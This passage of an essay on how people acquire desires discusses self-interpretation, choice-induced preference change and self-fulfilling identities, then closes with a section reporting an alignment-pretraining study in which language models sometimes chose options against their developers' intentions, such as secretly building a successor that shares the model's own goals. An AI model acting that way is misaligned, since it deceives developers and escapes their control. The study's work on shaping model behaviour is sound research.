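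Junker and colleagues point out that people aren't like this. People get tired of spaghetti, can tell from one bite that they dislike a dish, and don't need to have felt pain to be averse to it.

A more general problem is that the diner learns his preferences and his beliefs from the same evidence by the same rule. The more often he eats spaghetti, the more he expects it and the more he wants it. He can therefore never end up expecting one dish and wanting another, which brings back Klein's dilemma.

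A better rule would have to let preferences change independently of beliefs. Junker and colleagues think this will probably require representations of value that are not prior beliefs, and a non-Bayesian way of learning them. Reinforcement learning has both. If the diner's pleasure in the food determined what he learned to want, a single delicious plate of rabbit could make him prefer rabbit, even after a month of spaghetti, without changing what he expects the kitchen to serve tomorrow. But then his new preference would come from pleasure, which he already valued, rather than from an expectation.

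An agent could also count what happens to somebody else. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) trained an agent's preference distribution on an expert's demonstrations and found that this worked about as well as established methods for inferring goals from behaviour. An agent that learns this way won't come to prefer a hole unless the expert does. The method explains how a goal can pass from one agent to another, as it may have passed from the doctor's family to her, but it doesn't explain where the expert's goal came from.

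### Reading a purpose into one's own past

People may do something more sophisticated than counting. In the essay *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests that people get many of their values by interpreting their own behaviour. He calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" (a telos is a purpose).

Suppose a small girl follows her grandfather around his garden because she likes being near him. This attachment is built in, like hunger, reflexes and a baby's interest in faces, and it has nothing to do with plants. By age ten she has spent hundreds of hours among vegetables. If she asks what someone who behaves this way is trying to do, she could reasonably answer that such a person cares about gardens. She adopts that as her own aim. She borrows books on soil, asks for a greenhouse and grows things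 her grandfather never grew. This gives her more behaviour to interpret, so the process can repeat.

The purpose is fictitious because she wasn't pursuing it when she followed her grandfather around. But once she adopts it, it guides her actions, and it may last after he dies and the original cause is gone. On this account, an interpretation of the past has become a terminal desire.

Benson-Tilsen thinks this might solve a problem for evolution, which can't easily build a concept such as "avoid death" into a newborn's brain. But it can build in aversions to pain and to being lost, trapped or alone. Someone who notices that she avoids all of these may conclude that she is avoiding something they have in common, of which death is the extreme case.

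The same process could turn an instrumental desire into a terminal one. A man may start earning money to retire early. Twenty years later, the purpose that best fits his past behavior is simply making money, and if he adopts it, he will keep working long after he has enough. Benson-Tilsen offers this as one explanation of why some people seem to want money or power for its own sake, and admits there are probably many others.

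Reward learning and habit would also explain why someone keeps doing what she has done before, but they work differently from an adopted purpose. If the girl gardens because her grandfather praises her for it, reward learning makes her more likely to do whatever earned praise, and she should gradually lose interest when the praise stops. She doesn't need a view about what she was trying to achieve. If gardening is only a habit, she will keep weeding the same beds at the same time of day, but the habit gives her no reason to ask for a greenhouse. An adopted purpose should lead her to new ways of achieving it, including ways that nobody has rewarded.

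One test of this would be to stop her from gardening in her usual way and see whether she finds another. Benson-Tilsen proposes a test to distinguish his hypothesis from signalling, in which people act as if they had a value only to impress others. Someone who has adopted the value should still act on it when nobody is watching, while someone who is signalling has much less reason to. A more direct experiment would get two groups to do the same thing for the same reward, persuade each group to interpret it as serving a different purpose, and later give both groups a chance to pursue either purpose by some new means. If interpretation creates goals, the groups should choose differently, whereas reward and habit alone would give no reason for a difference.

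The main weakness of the hypothesis is that any behaviour fits many purposes. The girl's hours in the garden fit a love of vegetables, of fresh air or of old men's stories. Benson-Tilsen doesn't say how a person picks one, and he asks what the hypothesis would not explain. In his example, babies pay special attention to snakes without clearly being afraid of them, while many adults are afraid. People might notice their own attention and conclude that snakes are dangerous, but they could equally conclude that snakes are good to eat. Babies also pay special attention to faces, which few adults fear.

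A Humean would naturally suggest that people choose the interpretation whose purpose appeals to them. In that case, existing desires supply much of the motivation, and the interpretation only gives them a definite object.

### What choosing does to liking

Benson-Tilsen notes that his idea resembles self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Bem held that people often infer their attitudes from their own behavior, as an observer would, especially when they have no clear feelings to go by. If asked whether he likes spaghetti, the diner may reason that he must, since he always orders it.

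Someone who infers that she likes gardening might be discovering a liking she already had, or she might be mistaken about herself. She gains no new desire in either case, whereas Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis requires the inference to change what she wants.

He mentions the foot-in-the-door effect as possible evidence. People are more likely to put a large, ugly sign in their front garden if somebody has previously asked them to display a small one with a similar message. After displaying the small sign, they may conclude that the cause matters to them. But people sometimes do the opposite and treat a good deed as permission for a bad one, and a theory that relies on people inferring their purposes from their past actions has to explain why.

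Psychologists have studied the effects of choice with an experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item typically rises and the rejected one falls, which psychologists call spreading. According to self-perception theory, this happens because people infer from their choice that they like the item. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something good, and they reduce the discomfort by thinking less of it.

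Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that spreading, in which a chosen item gains on the rejected one in a second ranking, would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and their later choice gives more information about it. Suppose that everyone ranks one print two places above another, and that the average gap is still two places when they rank the prints again. Three quarters of them choose the print they first ranked higher. These people probably preferred it more strongly all along, so their average gap might be three places the second time. The others must then rank the print they chose one place above its rival, on average, to keep the overall gap at two. The chosen print has gained one place on the other in the larger group and three in the smaller, so the average spread is 1.5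 places even though nobody's preferences changed.

They found the same mistake in a study of four-year-olds by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. The children chose between two items they had rated equally, and then between the rejected item and a third with the same rating. The children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, which seemed to show that rejecting it had made them like it less. But slight preferences that never change would produce about the same result. If a child picks an apple over a banana, three of the six possible orders of apple, banana and cherry remain, and the cherry ranks above the banana in two of them, so children should choose the banana about a third of the time.

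Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice, to separate the effect of choosing from what a choice reveals about existing preferences. Between the two rankings, half of the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made that choice after the second ranking. The average spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing therefore can't have caused most of the spread, because it also appeared in people who had not yet chosen.

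In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. If choosing had no effect, a difference that large would arise about 6% of the time. Choosing may therefore have a real effect, but only about half as large as the traditional method would have suggested.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that spreading must occur even when preferences are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as it stands, although the result holds in a particular case. The assumption that the average gap stays the same is doubtful, since a print that did well in the first ranking partly by luck will tend to fall back in the next. The experiments don't depend on the proof, however.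 Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point out that spreading occurs in blind choice, where people pick without knowing which item they are picking. This matters more here, because a blind choice can't reveal what someone already liked.

Later researchers designed experiments that avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication had inflated it. This is good evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. The added liking is probably not just instrumental, since choosing a print doesn't make it more useful.

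Liking a print slightly more is a much smaller change than devoting one's life to medicine. Brehm's method usually starts with two things that people like about equally, so it measures how a choice strengthens a liking, not how a desire begins. Chen and Risen's students re-ranked their prints within the same session, so their results don't show how long such an effect lasts. These studies also test the effects of choices rather than expectations. If the doctor's case works this way, her family's expectation led her to choose medical school, and that choice made her like medicine more.

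### Keeping an identity true

Richard Ngo gives people's expectations about themselves a more direct role. In *On Goal-Models*, he suggests that people constantly adjust their lives to maintain ideas of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it directly. She has to choose between whole plans, and Ngo thinks she chooses the ones that best fit her idea of herself.

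Ngo develops the idea in *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026), where he describes an identity as a belief that makes itself true. His example is a former alcoholic who builds a strong identity around being sober, celebrating each milestone and telling his life story as one that sobriety transformed. This identity commits him to staying sober, because having a drink would contradict much of what he believes about himself. Ngo adds that people need to believe they are the kind of person who acts on good ideas, which may be why criticism can be so hard to take.

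Such a belief can't come from evidence alone. On the day the man stops drinking, Bayesian updating on his past would strongly favour "I am a drinker" over "I am a sober man", even though either belief would help to make itself true. FixDT would use a utility function to choose between them, which Ngo wants to avoid.

A reader of *On Goal-Models* objects by asking what makes some self-fulfilling identities preferable to others. Another reader replies that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that this preference ultimately depends on what their brains have rewarded in the past. The second reader adds that a strong enough identity can withstand a great deal of punishment, and that some people have kept theirs under torture.

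The first half of the reply can't explain the alcoholic's change, because he abandoned his earlier identity. Past reward doesn't obviously explain it either, since alcohol had rewarded him for years. He presumably also wanted to keep his family or stay alive, and these desires made the sober identity attractive. Ngo's own theory allows for these desires, because it traces higher goals back to built-in drives. So the sober identity began as a means to something he already wanted.

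The second half of the reply suggests that an identity can outlast the desires that led someone to adopt it. Suppose doctors could give the man a pill that made alcohol harmless and non-addictive for him. If he wanted to be sober only for his health and his family, he would have no reason to refuse a glass of wine. He might refuse anyway, because he has become someone who doesn't drink. In that case, sobriety now matters to him for its own sake.

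The doctor's belief could have developed in the same way. As a child she wanted her parents' approval, and the identity "I'm going to be a doctor" earned it. She chose her subjects, friends and summer jobs to fit, and each choice gave her more reason to believe she would become one. By the time she is 25, the belief may no longer depend on what her parents think.

People can also keep an identity without living up to it. Ngo notes that they avoid evidence that might contradict their self-image. A man who thinks of himself as generous can keep thinking so by giving more to charity or by not adding up what he gave last year. His expectation of himself works as a goal only if it leads him to give more.

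### Language models that read about AI

A language model learns to predict text, and some of that text describes how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model that reads such descriptions comes to behave accordingly. They trained versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which went against its developers' intentions. For example, it could design its successor to share its developers' goals or secretly to share its own. With ordinary training text, the model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the text,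 raised it to 51%, while the same amount about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9%. On questions that none of the invented documents covered, the figures were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order, so only the good examples carried over to new situations. After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples.

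The good examples had a large effect, although Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. It is less clear that the models acquired desires. Anthropic, the AI company, compares a model at this stage to an author who has to imagine the beliefs and aims of the characters in a story. When someone tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it answers by predicting what such a character would do, and that answer is also its action. A prediction becomes a guide to action when people use the predictor as an agent, much as the detective's forecast does when the shopper uses it as his shopping list. If the model had a goal, we would expect it to try other means when somebody blocked the first, but a single choice between two written options can't show whether it would.
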